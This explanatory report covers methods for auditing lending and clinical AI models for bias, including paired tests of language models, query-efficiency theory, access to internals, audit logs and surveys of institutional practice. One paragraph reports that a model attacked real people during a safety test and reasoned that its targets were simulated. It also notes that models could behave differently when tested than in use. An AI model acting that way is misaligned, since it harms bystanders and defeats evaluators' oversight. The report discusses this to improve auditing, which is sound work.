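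Auditors can often switch this randomness off. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) does so and adds one phrase at a time to descriptions of emergency patients, so that any change in the urgency the model assigns comes from the phrase. But if a hospital's product runs with the randomness on, its answers will vary, and the auditor also needs to measure that variation by repeating queries at the product's settings.

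Language models are also sensitive to wording, so a changed answer after a gender swap does not by itself show gender bias. In *Compared to What?* (2026), Yang, Levy and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When the researchers instead paraphrased one sentence and kept the gender the same, the model changed 14.1% of its answers, a statistically indistinguishable rate.

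One proposed method compares every paired test with harmless rewordings that change about as many words. When it was applied to an earlier study, which had reported that patients' gender and writing style influenced models' treatment advice, only 5 of 120 comparisons remained significant. The method did detect clear gender bias in how models inferred people's occupations from short biographies.

The comparison matters most for studies that count how often answers change. Random sensitivity to wording should turn refusals into approvals about as often as the reverse, so it is less likely to explain a finding that Black applicants are consistently worse off. A particular word can still shift a model's answers in one direction for reasons unrelated to race, but testing many names, or several signals of race, reduces this risk.

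The auditor may also test the wrong system. A company that builds a product on a language model usually adds instructions that users can't see, such as a description of a bank's lending policy, and tests of the underlying model leave these out. The provider may also update the model without telling anyone. An auditor should therefore test the finished product where possible, record the version and date, and keep a fixed set of queries to send again later. If the answers change by more than they usually vary between runs, the earlier audit no longer describes the product.

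### Mortgage applications

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) ran an early paired test of language models as mortgage underwriters in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*. They made six versions of each of 1,000 real applications from 2022, one for each combination of two races and three credit scores. They then asked GPT-4 Turbo, one of OpenAI's most advanced models at the time, whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. In further experiments, they replaced the stated race with a name or a city, or told the model to "use no bias".

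| How the application signalled race | Black applicants' approval rate, relative to white applicants' | Black applicants' interest rate, relative to white applicants' |
|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 8.5 points lower | 0.35 points higher |
| Applicant's name | 1.3 points lower | 0.10 points higher |
| City with a large or small Black population | No significant difference | 0.06 points higher |
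| Stated outright, with the instruction to use no bias | No significant difference | 0.14 points higher |

The gaps were larger for riskier applicants. A Black applicant with a credit score about 60 points below average was 13.3 percentage points less likely to be approved than an otherwise identical white applicant.

To put the main result in context, the researchers calculated how far a white applicant's credit score would have to fall to have the same effect:

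equivalent fall = (approval gap ÷ effect of one standard deviation of credit score) × standard deviation

For GPT-4 Turbo this is 8.5 ÷ 4.3 × 61, or about 120 points. The average across models was 52, excluding one that approved every application. GPT-4 Turbo's figure is higher partly because its approvals depended so little on credit scores. The same calculation for its interest rates gives about 30 points.

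All eight models in the study, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants. The pattern in approvals was less consistent, partly because Meta's two models approved almost everyone. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus answered nearly every query about a white applicant but only 74% of those about a Black applicant, often replying instead that race should not be a factor. An auditor who discarded the unanswered queries would miss this difference.

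These models are now well out of date, and the later evidence is mixed. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open-weight models on 8,373 applications that real lenders had refused, each from a neighbourhood with a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population. The researchers made a second version of each application, set in a mostly white neighbourhood of similar income in the same metropolitan area. The applications gave the neighbourhood's minority percentage but not the applicant's race.

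Llama-3.1-8B refused the same applications significantly more often when they were placed in minority neighbourhoods, in all 15 combinations of state and racial group. In New York, it refused 54.7% of applications in the Hispanic-neighbourhood version and 34.0% in the white-neighbourhood version. Mistral-7B's decisions showed almost no gap, but its reasons differed. Among the New York applications it refused in both versions, it gave "other" as a reason, which an applicant cannot act on, for 51.3% in the Hispanic-neighbourhood version and 7.7% in the white-neighbourhood version. A model adapted for finance cited credit history more often for some minority neighbourhoods, although the applications contained no credit history.

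In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) found no such gap. They sent Google's Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of invented applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.27% of the white-named applicants and 27.13% of the Black-named ones. Only 22 pairs got different decisions, 12 in favour of the white-named applicant and 10 in favour of the Black-named one.

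Tripathy and Buckmann also found equal treatment in Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the widest gaps in the neighbourhood study. Their applications included a credit score, while those in the neighbourhood study did not, which may have led the model to rely more on the neighbourhood. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this, and that they used a message format the models were not trained on. A name is also a weaker signal than a stated minority percentage. An auditor should therefore be wary of calling a language model biased or unbiased without stating what information it was given.

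Instructions to be fair were just as unpredictable. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" removed its approval gap. In the neighbourhood study, telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood reduced its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair lending examiner increased the gap to 14.1. Reminding another model, Qwen2.5-7B, of credit discrimination law widened its gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points. Tripathy and Buckmann found instructions that never mentioned race but made Gemma approve far fewer applicants with Black-sounding names. A bank that relies on an instruction needs to test it with its own model and forms. Neither of these 2026 studies included that year's leading commercial models, so it is still unclear how those models would treat the same applications.

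### Clinical recommendations

Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested nine language models on 1,000 emergency department cases, presenting each case with 32 different patient backgrounds and the same clinical details. The models made more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). They recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as having a high income, and no further tests more often for those described as having a low income. The largest differences concerned mental health. The review *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended a mental health assessment about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other groups.

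In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 on 500 cases, each presented with the same 32 labels and with no label. They found no improvement over its predecessor, GPT-4o. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended a mental health assessment in every case, whatever the patient's symptoms, whereas GPT-4o had done so for comparable groups in 41% to 73% of cases. These results may not apply to models OpenAI has released since.

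In 2026, researchers repeated the test on OpenEvidence, a product that tens of thousands of US doctors use every day and that bases its answers on medical literature. *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* covers 100 cases and 20 labels. The product was consistent about urgency, tests and treatment, but not about mental health screening:

| Label added to the case | Responses recommending mental health screening |
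|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| Transgender | 22–24% |
| Black transgender woman | 47% |
| Unhoused | 78–87% |

This test is more relevant to patients than a test of a language model on its own, because doctors use this product. The results also suggest that drawing on medical literature may help more where there are established clinical rules than where there is more room for judgement. However, the test did not compare the product with a version that lacked the literature.

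The harm from these differences is harder to judge. Some groups have higher rates of depression, and a doctor might reasonably screen an unhoused patient more readily. But a patient who comes in with a broken wrist may not want the hospital to screen her for depression because of her identity. A paired test shows that the advice changed, but doctors still have to decide which version was right. The answer may also depend on how much information the model has about the patient. *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examines this by varying both the clinical detail and the patient's description across 100 invented cases.

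### What changing a name or a race label leaves out

A paired test changes only the word on the form, so it is a good test for disparate treatment but reveals little about disparate impact. The bank in the earlier example, with an AIR of 0.75, approves 45% of one group and 60% of the other. If its model never receives names or race, every paired test on a name will show no difference despite this gap. To find the gap by querying the model, the auditor would have to send it a realistic sample of applicants from each group, with their actual incomes, debts and credit histories.

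Race affects people's lives before they apply for a loan. A Black applicant may have smaller savings because his parents couldn't buy a house, and a shorter credit history because no bank had a branch nearby. Changing "white" to "Black" on an application while keeping the savings and credit history the same describes a Black applicant who wasn't affected in these ways. Such people exist, and a lender should treat them equally, but they don't represent everyone the model refuses.

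The label can also change more than the auditor intended, because names suggest social class and age as well as race. Bowen and co-authors used only names that more than 80% of people in a survey associated with one race, but this doesn't remove the other associations. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, separates some of these effects across 9,346 pairs of cases. One test changes the patient's gender but keeps the name, while another replaces the name with one from the same gender and racial group. If changing the name alters the model's answers as much as changing the gender, gender is probably not the cause.

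In medicine, some details about a patient should change a model's advice. Abdominal pain raises different possibilities in a young woman and a young man, because only the woman might have an ectopic pregnancy. A homeless patient may need a hospital bed after an operation that would otherwise let her go home the same day. An auditor who expects identical advice in these cases would mistake appropriate differences for errors.

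An auditor could change a person's circumstances along with the race label, for example by shortening the credit history and reducing the deposit. But she would first have to decide how much shorter the history would be and how much of that difference to attribute to race. She cannot learn this by querying the model, because the answer depends on how people come to have their credit histories.

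## What query testing cannot establish about an opaque model

An auditor can query a model on only a finite number of cases, so a clean result does not rule out problems in untested cases. The tested model may also differ from the system used for real applicants and patients.

### How many queries a finding needs

Suppose a deterioration model gives one patient in every 1,000 a risk that is far too low. If a share p of cases has the fault, the probability that n random queries all miss it is

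(1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault affects a proportion p of cases, the chance that n random queries all miss it falls to 5% when n is about 3 ÷ p. An auditor therefore needs about 3,000 random queries for a 95% chance of encountering a fault that affects one case in 1,000 at least once, and about 300,000 for a fault that affects one in 100,000. If 3,000 random queries reveal no fault, the auditor can be 95% confident only that faults affect fewer than about one patient in 1,000. A hospital group that scores 500,000 patients a year could still have hundreds of affected patients.

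The auditor also has to recognise the fault. They can't tell whether a predicted risk of 4% is wrong unless they know what happened to the patient or have a rule for what the answer should be.

Measuring a gap between two groups has its own minimum. At the usual 5% significance level, an audit with an 80% chance of detecting a real gap needs roughly

people per group = 15.7 × r × (1 − r) ÷ gap²

where r is the average of the two approval rates. If a bank approves 50% of one group and 55% of the other, the auditor needs about 1,570 people in each, and even then one such audit in five would miss the gap. A gap half that size takes four times as many people, about 6,300 per group.

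Paired tests need far fewer queries. Suppose a model approves only the white-named copy in 6% of pairs and only the Black-named copy in 1%. The gap is again five points, but about 220 pairs are enough to detect it, because the two copies share every other characteristic. Pairing reduces the number of queries needed to measure the effect of the name, but not the number needed to measure the gap among the bank's real applicants.

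### Many subgroups

An auditor who wants the same precision for 26 subgroups, such as combinations of age, sex and ethnicity, needs about 41,000 people plus a comparison group. Even if the model treats all 26 equally, there is a 74% chance that at least one will look unfairly treated at the 5% level, assuming the tests are independent. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by 26 and test each subgroup at about the 0.2% level. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it doubles the sample to about 3,100 people per subgroup, or 81,000 across all 26.

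A less strict correction tolerates a few false alarms. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) aims to limit the expected share of flagged subgroups that are flagged wrongly. With a limit of 5%, an auditor who flags 40 subgroups should expect at most about two mistakes, although the guarantee is exact only for very large samples. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) bounds the disparities of all the subgroups at once using the bootstrap, which resamples the audit's data many times to see how much the results vary. The auditor can then certify that a model performs adequately for some subgroups, as well as flag the ones it fails.

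None of these corrections makes up for having too few people in a subgroup. One simulation in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) spreads 1,000 cases over 26 subgroups, or about 38 in each. An approval rate of 50% among 38 people has a margin of error of 16 percentage points either way. The paper's method tests whether a disparity exceeds a stated tolerance, which is more realistic with samples of this size than testing whether any disparity exists.

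A regulator who acted only on proven gaps would reward a bank for having little data on a group. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) proposes fairness measures, based on hypothesis tests, that instead encourage developers to collect more data on small subgroups.

### Choosing queries well

Random queries are wasteful if the auditor knows what kind of rule the model follows. Suppose a lender approves everyone whose income is above a secret cut-off between $0 and $102,400. The auditor first asks about an income of $51,200. If the lender approves it, the cut-off is lower, and the next query is $25,600. Ten such queries locate the cut-off to within $100. If the auditor also knows the incomes of the two groups being compared, the auditor can calculate the gap in their approval rates without more queries.

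*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) develops a theory of such audits, in which the auditor estimates the gap in approval rates to within an error of ε. Random sampling takes on the order of 1 ÷ ε² queries, whatever the model. The paper also covers linear models, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a cut-off, in populations where each group's characteristics follow a bell curve. In this setting, a version of the income search takes a number of queries roughly proportional to the number of inputs. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of queries for random sampling but adds only a query or two per input to the search.

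This guarantee assumes that the auditor knows both the family of models and the distribution of applicants in each group. If the lender in the example also approves homeowners with low incomes, the search still returns a cut-off, but the gap calculated from it is wrong. US auditors of car loans often don't know the distribution either, because they rarely have data on applicants' race. Yan and Zhang prove that if a family is flexible enough to fit many patterns, there are models and populations for which no strategy does much better than random sampling.

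They also consider a stronger guarantee, under which the estimate stays correct if the company later replaces its model with any other from the same family that gives the same answers to the audit's queries. This can require far more queries. In one of their examples, with a million possible applicants and no restriction on the model, about two dozen random queries are usually enough to estimate the gap to within 25 points. The stronger guarantee would require about half a million. Godinot (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proves that for audits of this kind, no strategy beats random sampling if the model can fit any data. Large models in common use come close enough to fitting any data for the result to matter in practice.

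Later researchers have relaxed some of the assumptions. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) gives guarantees that hold for any distribution of applicants, though the auditor still needs a pool of realistic applicants. The method learns how the model treats members of different groups relative to one another, without reconstructing the whole model. The number of queries grows with the variety of such comparisons the model family allows, so very flexible models still require many queries.

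According to *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026), Yan and Zhang's method does not scale to language models. The paper's alternative trains two small surrogate models that agree with the audited model's answers so far, one with the largest gap in AUC between groups that those answers allow and one with the smallest. The auditor then queries the audited model on the cases where the surrogates disagree most, and repeats the process until the two gaps are close together. The table compares this method with random sampling balanced across groups.

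| Task | Permitted error in the AUC gap | Random queries | Chosen queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic comments, with a planted gap of about 0.14 | 0.02 | 5,956 | 144 |
| The same | 0.05 | 452 | 80 |
| Inferring occupations with GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model | 0.02 | 1,748 | 340 |
| The same | 0.05 | 212 | 148 |

The headline reduction in queries, a factor of 41, comes from the planted gap at the stricter tolerance. On the commercial model, choosing queries reduced the number needed by a factor of five at best, and the true gap was only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an estimate within 0.02 could barely distinguish it from zero. The researchers also knew the true gap, so they could see when the average error had fallen far enough. An auditor in the field would have to rely on the interval between the two surrogates, which may be wrong if neither resembles the audited model. The method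 also needs a large pool of cases with known outcomes and groups, about 50,000 in each test. Hospitals may have such a pool, but a lender has no outcomes for the people it refused.

### The argument for looking inside

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. One reason they give is that an auditor with a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but, without further assumptions, cannot show that none exists. They add that auditors choose queries based on their own ideas about what might go wrong, so they tend to miss unusual failures.

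Access to a model's internals makes the search for failures more efficient. In a neural network, an auditor can calculate the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each input in a single calculation, and use it to move towards inputs on which the model fails. With queries alone, she would have to estimate the same information by changing one input at a time. This advantage matters less for the boosted trees that many lenders use, because their predictions change in steps and have no useful gradient. But an auditor with access to the internals can still see exactly where the steps are.

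Internals can also provide evidence about what information a model does not use. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a chatbot tailors its answers to each user's politics. With queries alone, the auditor can only inspect the answers for signs of tailoring. If a classifier given the model's internal activity could not tell conservative users from liberal ones, the auditor would have stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't do this. An auditor could similarly test whether a mortgage model encodes applicants' race. Finding that it does would be less informative, since a model can encode an applicant's probable race without using it in the decision.

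Auditors need training data and documents to learn some things that queries can't show. Queries to the care-management algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied could have shown that its score rose with past spending. But only from the documentation could an auditor learn that the manufacturer had trained it to predict costs, which was the source of the bias. Training records let an auditor check whether the patients used for testing were also in the training data, since that overlap would make the model look more accurate than it is. A developer's own test results let the auditor focus on tests that the developer didn't run.

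Most evidence that white-box methods are powerful comes from image classifiers and language models, which have an enormous number of possible inputs. A credit model with 25 input variables is easier to explore from outside. In the stroke-model experiment described earlier, queries alone exposed 23 of 24 planted flaws. Goyal and colleagues found that data and computing power mattered more than access for estimating a gap between groups. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* adds that black-box tests work on any kind of model, so a regulator can apply the same test to one bank's scorecard and another's neural network.

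The two positions are compatible because they concern different findings. Queries work well for estimating how often a model approves each group, or whether a name changes its decision, but poorly for ruling out rare failures or finding the cause of a disparity. White-box access does not fully rule out rare failures either. An auditor can read a scorecard's table of points and know everything it will do, but Casper and colleagues acknowledge that understanding a large network this thoroughly is still an open challenge. For most lending and hospital models, documents would probably add more to a query audit than weights, because the documents record the training target, the population and the intended use.

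### Secrecy, security and patients' privacy

Developers worry that auditors will leak their models. A competitor could copy a leaked credit model, and a criminal could study a leaked fraud detector. Casper and colleagues accept that deeper access increases these risks, but they think safeguards can reduce them to about the level developers already accept from their own employees. Employees may be the greater danger, since rival developers regularly try to recruit them.

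Query access can expose a model to copying, because an auditor who builds a very good surrogate has nearly reproduced it. Ajarra and Basu criticise auditing methods that reconstruct the model for this reason. They prove that finding a limited set of their group comparisons that would identify the model is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. A vendor might therefore accept their kind of audit more readily, although a result about the hardest cases doesn't prove that any particular model is safe from copying.

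A hospital's test queries are often confidential themselves. Realistic tests of a model that summarises notes need realistic notes, and sending real ones to a vendor may disclose patients' information. Biswas and colleagues point out that data protection law restricts such transfers, while public test sets may not resemble the hospital's patients. Hartmann and colleagues see a similar conflict between large audits and the European duty to minimise the use of personal data. Invented notes avoid the legal problem but may leave out the abbreviations, contradictions and missing results that cause a model to fail. Access to training data raises the same concern, because a hospital model is usually trained on patients' records.

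### The tested model and the system in use

An audit of a model alone does not cover the other software and the people that a bank or hospital uses with it. The simplest example is the cut-off, which a bank can change without changing the model. Suppose a bank using a credit model lends at up to a 10% risk of default and approves 75% of one group and 66% of another, an adverse impact ratio (AIR) of 0.88. If the bank lowers the limit to 5%, the rates might be 50% and 35%, an AIR of 0.70.

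The software that prepares the inputs can introduce faults too. Suppose a hospital's system enters a normal value whenever a patient has no lactate result. An auditor who queries the deterioration model only with complete records will not see how this substitution affects patients who had no lactate test.

Query testing also misses changes that staff make to a model's decisions. If a model approves 60% of applicants in each of two groups, an auditor who queries it will find no gap in approval rates. But loan officers may then reverse a quarter of the refusals in one group and only 5% in the other, so that the bank approves 70% of the first group and 62% of the second. An auditor can find this gap in the bank's decision records but not by querying the model.

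Several versions of a system may also run at the same time. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) describe an imaginary bank that adapts a language model to answer customers' questions about mortgages and releases each update to some customers first. One customer follows the model's advice, and the bank's underwriters later say the recommended mortgage doesn't suit his income. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version answered him, which hidden instructions and settings it used, who approved them, and whether engineers had applied an emergency fix. In many organisations this information is scattered across code repositories, configuration files and emails.

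In the researchers' second example, a health system finds that patients with abnormal test results are getting follow-up appointments late. Their doctors had used a language model to draft visit notes. The investigators need the model's version history and a record of how often doctors accepted a draft with hardly any edits. Even complete records may not reflect current conditions, because the population can change after the audit, as discussed earlier under drift.

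Language models may also respond to the test itself. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people outside the test. According to AISI (2026), the attack caused no real-world harm. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated as part of the test. Other companies' models gave similar results. The investigators advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour is presumably weaker evidence if the model has identified the test. These findings don't show that a language model would assess a loan or a patient differently during an audit, but they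 give auditors a reason to use realistic cases and compare the results with records of live decisions.

A developer with an interest in the result can also present a model that passes query tests but behaves differently in use.

### Remedies and what they cost

There are at least five ways to reduce these uncertainties, and each addresses a different one.

| Remedy | What it helps to establish | Main cost | Maturity in December 2026 |
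|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised access to internals | Why the model behaves as it does | Specialists' time, secure rooms or interfaces | Routine in other industries, no settled norms for AI |
| Tamper-evident logs | What was running, and who approved it | Connecting the records of several organisations | Working prototypes |
| Cryptographic proof | Whether the audited model gave a particular answer | Far more computing than the answer itself | Practical for small models, research for large ones |
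| Test plan fixed in advance | Whether the auditor chose the test after seeing the results | Planning time | Ready to use |
| Pooled queries | The gap across a wider population | Coordination and trust between auditors | Simulations |

**Supervised access.** Casper and colleagues describe three ways to let auditors study a model's internals without taking a copy. First, the developer can provide an interface for running analyses remotely. In one version, auditors get full access to a mock model and mock data, write their tests on those, and submit the tests for the developer to run on the real ones. This would suit a hospital vendor whose model was trained on patient records. Second, the developer can host auditors in a secure room on its premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly inspects nuclear facilities on site. Third, the developer can rely on legal measures such as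 confidentiality clauses, rules against conflicts of interest and penalties for breaking them, as in financial auditing.

The secure room is the most flexible of these for the auditor, but it requires travel and the developer's cooperation. For a credit scorecard, the auditor may need little more than a desk at the bank for a few days. Interfaces are hard to design because some combinations of internal information would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure for settling disputes over individual requests. They describe designing a comprehensive, flexible and secure interface as an open research problem. They also expect developers to limit access unless the law requires it, and regulators' powers to demand access vary under the rules described earlier.

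Each entry in a tamper-evident log includes a hash of the entry before it. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file, so rewriting an old entry breaks every later link. Ojewale and colleagues propose recording both technical events, such as a new version or a changed instruction, and decisions, such as who approved a release and on what conditions. They have published a software library for this and report that it adds little work for engineers. It is harder to persuade a model provider, a software vendor and a hospital to use shared identifiers, so that an investigator can follow a change from one organisation to the next.

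Kareem and Çeliktaş propose a log for individual credit decisions. Before using a model, the lender publishes a diagram of the causes that may legitimately affect a decision. It then signs a record of each decision, including the diagram's hash, so it can't choose a more convenient explanation after a complaint. Their prototype produced 4,120 records a second on a server with 32 parallel workers, or over 350 million a day. The paper also reports a much faster time for a single worker, which is hard to reconcile with this figure, but either speed is ample for a bank. The applicants were synthetic. The log can show that nobody has altered a record since it was signed, but not that the record was true when the lender created it, so the design assumes that the lender is honest at that point.

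A provider can publish a cryptographic commitment, similar to a hash, to the model that the auditor tested, then supply a zero-knowledge proof with each later answer. The proof shows, without revealing the weights, that the committed model produced the answer. Engineers translate the model's calculations into a long list of arithmetic conditions, and the proof shows that the answer satisfies all of them. *zkComposer* (2026), one of several attempts to make such proofs more efficient, notes that producing them takes substantially more computation than running the model.

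For small models, the computing time is already manageable. In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), each proof for models that work on tables of data took less than a second to produce and 135 to 327 milliseconds to check. Running the same models without a proof takes microseconds. A bank that handles 400 applications a day would need less than seven minutes of computing to prove them all. A hospital that scores 1,000 patients every 15 minutes makes 96,000 predictions a day, and proving them all could take up to 27 hours on the same equipment. The hospital could buy more machines, or it could prove only a random 1% of predictions, which would leave most patients without a proof for their own.

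Language models are much larger. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways of governing AI models in use and classed cryptographic proof as "requires R&D", meaning roughly five to ten years from deployment. None of the four vendors in that study sold it. An examiner who can visit the bank can instead compare the hash of the model file on the live system with the hash of the file the auditor tested, which is cheaper and needs no new technology. Neither the proof nor the hash covers the cut-off, the preparation of inputs or the loan officers' overrides unless someone includes them.

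Before sending any queries, the auditor should write down the subgroups, the sample sizes, the measure of disparity and the result that would count as a failure, then deposit this plan with someone other than the developer. Readers can then correct for the number of tests, because they don't have to guess how many comparisons she tried and left out. The plan also protects the developer from an auditor who is determined to find something. She can't anticipate every fault, so she should also explore freely, label those findings as exploratory and confirm them on fresh cases. Planning takes a few days and is the easiest of the remedies, so there is little reason for any audit to omit it.

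**Pooled queries.** Hospitals could share the cost of an audit and cover a wider range of patients by pooling their queries. In the system that Biswas and colleagues propose, each auditor queries the model with its own cases and shares only four counts: how many cases it has from each of two groups, and how many in each group received a positive decision. Adding up the counts gives the same result as one large audit. Averaging the auditors' separate estimates may not, as in this invented example of a model that recommends specialist referrals.

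| | Group A referred | Group B referred | Gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer centre | 80 of 100 (80%) | 9 of 10 (90%) | −10 points |
| Walk-in clinic | 2 of 10 (20%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | −10 points |
| Together | 82 of 110 (74.5%) | 39 of 110 (35.5%) | +39 points |

The average of the two estimates is −10 points, while the gap across all patients combined is +39. Biswas and colleagues treat the combined figure as correct, which it is for their question about the overall population. But most of group A's patients here are at the cancer centre, where more people need a specialist. An auditor who wants to know whether the model treats similar patients alike should look at each site separately.

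Pooling also depends on the auditors' honesty. The proposed system works in rounds and gives less weight to auditors whose reports are inconsistent between rounds. In simulations with language models, when 23% of the auditors were dishonest, the error in the estimated gap stayed between 0.02 and 0.05, compared with up to 0.26 for other methods of combining reports. Even when 49% were dishonest, no very unfair or moderately unfair model passed as fair. Models close to fair were the hardest to judge, because a small error could reverse the verdict.

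The extra computing is negligible, but the assumptions are strong. Someone must approve every auditor in advance, the honest auditors' cases must together represent the whole population, and the provider must answer audit queries in the same way it answers ordinary ones. A hospital with only one or two patients from a group would also have to be careful, since even a count can reveal what the model decided about a particular person.

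## Who does the auditing: interviews and surveys

Employees of banks, insurers and hospitals do most of the checks on the models their organisations use, and rarely publish their findings. Outsiders know about this work mainly from interviews with people who test credit models and from surveys in which hospitals and insurers describe their own practices.

### Inside a lender's fair lending team

Black and colleagues interviewed 35 people for their study of fair lending programmes: 11 engineers, 10 people from outside firms such as testing vendors, 7 lawyers and 7 current or former regulators. Everyone who worked at a lender covered by fair lending law described a designated team that checks for discrimination.

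The team usually starts by rating each model's risk, based largely on how directly the model affects customers. A model that approves loans or sets interest rates gets the deepest review, while one that schedules reminder letters might get a brief one.

Reviewers then check the model's inputs for protected characteristics, ask whether each remaining variable has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness, and test statistically whether any is a close proxy for race or sex. A former regulator described lenders that keep red, yellow and green lists of variables. Developers may not use red variables, yellow ones need further analysis, and green ones have a clear and defensible link to credit.

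Only the riskiest models get a full test for disparate impact. The usual measures are adverse impact ratios, standardized mean differences and marginal effects (in their simplest form, differences in approval rates). Most lenders test only for race and sex, although the law also covers age, national origin and other characteristics. One engineer said firms had little interest in testing for the others because regulators seemed satisfied without it.

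An institution that has an audit procedure may still not test a model. A lawyer at one institution said it generally saw little value in statistical testing when a model used ordinary credit data, partly because it wasn't sure what it would change after the test.

### How much accuracy lenders will give up

If a model shows a disparity, the team may look for a less discriminatory alternative (LDA), which it then has to persuade the original model's developers to accept. Many participants said that their firms would tolerate almost no loss of performance. One described modellers who rejected alternatives with Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistics of 0.49 and 0.48 when the original's was 0.50. Another had heard modellers argue that a change of one millionth in AUC was meaningful, although no lender can measure AUC nearly that precisely.

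Two participants pointed out that lenders often let a model's performance decline by several percent through drift before they retrain it, yet refuse a smaller loss that would narrow a racial gap. The comparison isn't exact, because retraining costs money, while a lender choosing between two finished models can just take the better-performing one. But it undermines the claim that the business can't survive a loss of that size.

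The fair lending team advises, but business executives decide whether to adopt the alternative. They may keep the original model and accept the legal risk. The lender then typically writes a memo for its regulator describing the model, its variables and performance, the test results, any alternatives found and the reasons for rejecting them. An engineer who had also worked as a regulator said that many institutions mainly wanted their search for alternatives to look credible.

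### Why modellers do not see data on race

Many lenders keep demographic data away from the people who build their models because they fear disparate treatment claims. A separate group of reviewers holds the data and runs the tests. At some lenders, the developers can't see the results either. One engineer described being told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it, which led to slow rounds of guesswork. Another participant left a job partly because of this arrangement.

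Black and colleagues reject the legal theory behind the strictest version of this separation, but lenders are reluctant to test the point in court. As a compromise, one institution lets its developers run an automatic tool that reports a model's disparity without revealing anyone's race, but only a limited number of times. With unlimited runs, a developer could change one input at a time and use the changes in disparity to work out which inputs track race. Other firms now let a single team finish the most accurate model before testing it for disparities.

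Separating reviewers from developers helps auditing because the reviewers haven't spent months building the model they are judging. This worked well enough when a scorecard had a dozen variables and it was easy to guess which one to remove. With a large machine-learning model, developers need the reviewers' results to know what to fix.

### Examinations and lawsuits

Participants worried more about examinations than about lawsuits. Examiners visit regularly, whether or not anyone has complained, and can direct a lender to correct weaknesses before a formal case begins. A refused applicant seldom has evidence that a model treated other people differently. One lawyer said the institution documented its searches for LDAs more to avoid an unpleasant examination than because of litigation, and that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review".

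Black and colleagues approached more than 100 people, largely through their own contacts and referrals, and interviewed nobody from smaller lenders or state regulators. The people who agreed to discuss their employer's fairness work probably came from firms that do more of it, and they may have described it generously. The study is good evidence of how these programmes operate and why people in them are frustrated, but not of how common each practice is.

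The interviews also took place before the CFPB removed disparate impact from its credit rules in 2026. That change and the earlier order to national bank examiners to stop looking for disparate impact have weakened the pressure that participants said mattered most. One lawyer had noted that testing without a legal mandate can add legal risk because it creates a record of disparities, and a car lender might now decide that it is safer not to test. Mortgage lenders have more reason to continue because the Fair Housing Act still applies to them. Nobody has yet published evidence of how many lenders have cut back on testing.

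### Hospitals

Hospitals have no equivalent of the fair lending examination, so their testing is closer to voluntary. Paige Nong and colleagues (2025) analyzed a 2023 national survey in which 65% of US hospitals reported using predictive models. Healthcare Dive reported that 61% of those hospitals had tested the models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias.

Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed the next round of the survey, when 71% of hospitals used predictive models. They report that 74% of those hospitals tested for bias. It would be a mistake to read this as a rise from 44% in one year, because the 74% includes hospitals that tested only a few of their models. The share that tested all or most of them is the closer comparison:

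| Type of check | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | Some or few models, 2024 | Didn't know, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 44% | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Monitoring after launch | Not asked | 58% | 20% | 18% |

Hardly any hospitals said they did no testing. About four in five of those that didn't report a test for bias said they didn't know whether one had been done, although the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's technology, typically the chief information officer. That is worrying, because a hospital is unlikely to act on a test its head of technology hasn't heard of. The figures are self-reported and come from about half of the hospitals invited, and a "test for bias" could mean anything from one comparison of averages to a full audit.

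Hospitals were more likely to test models locally if they had high operating margins, built their own models or belonged to a larger health system. In a University of Minnesota statement, Nong said that many better-funded hospitals can design models for their own patients and evaluate them in-house, while poorer hospitals buy off-the-shelf products that may not suit the people they treat.

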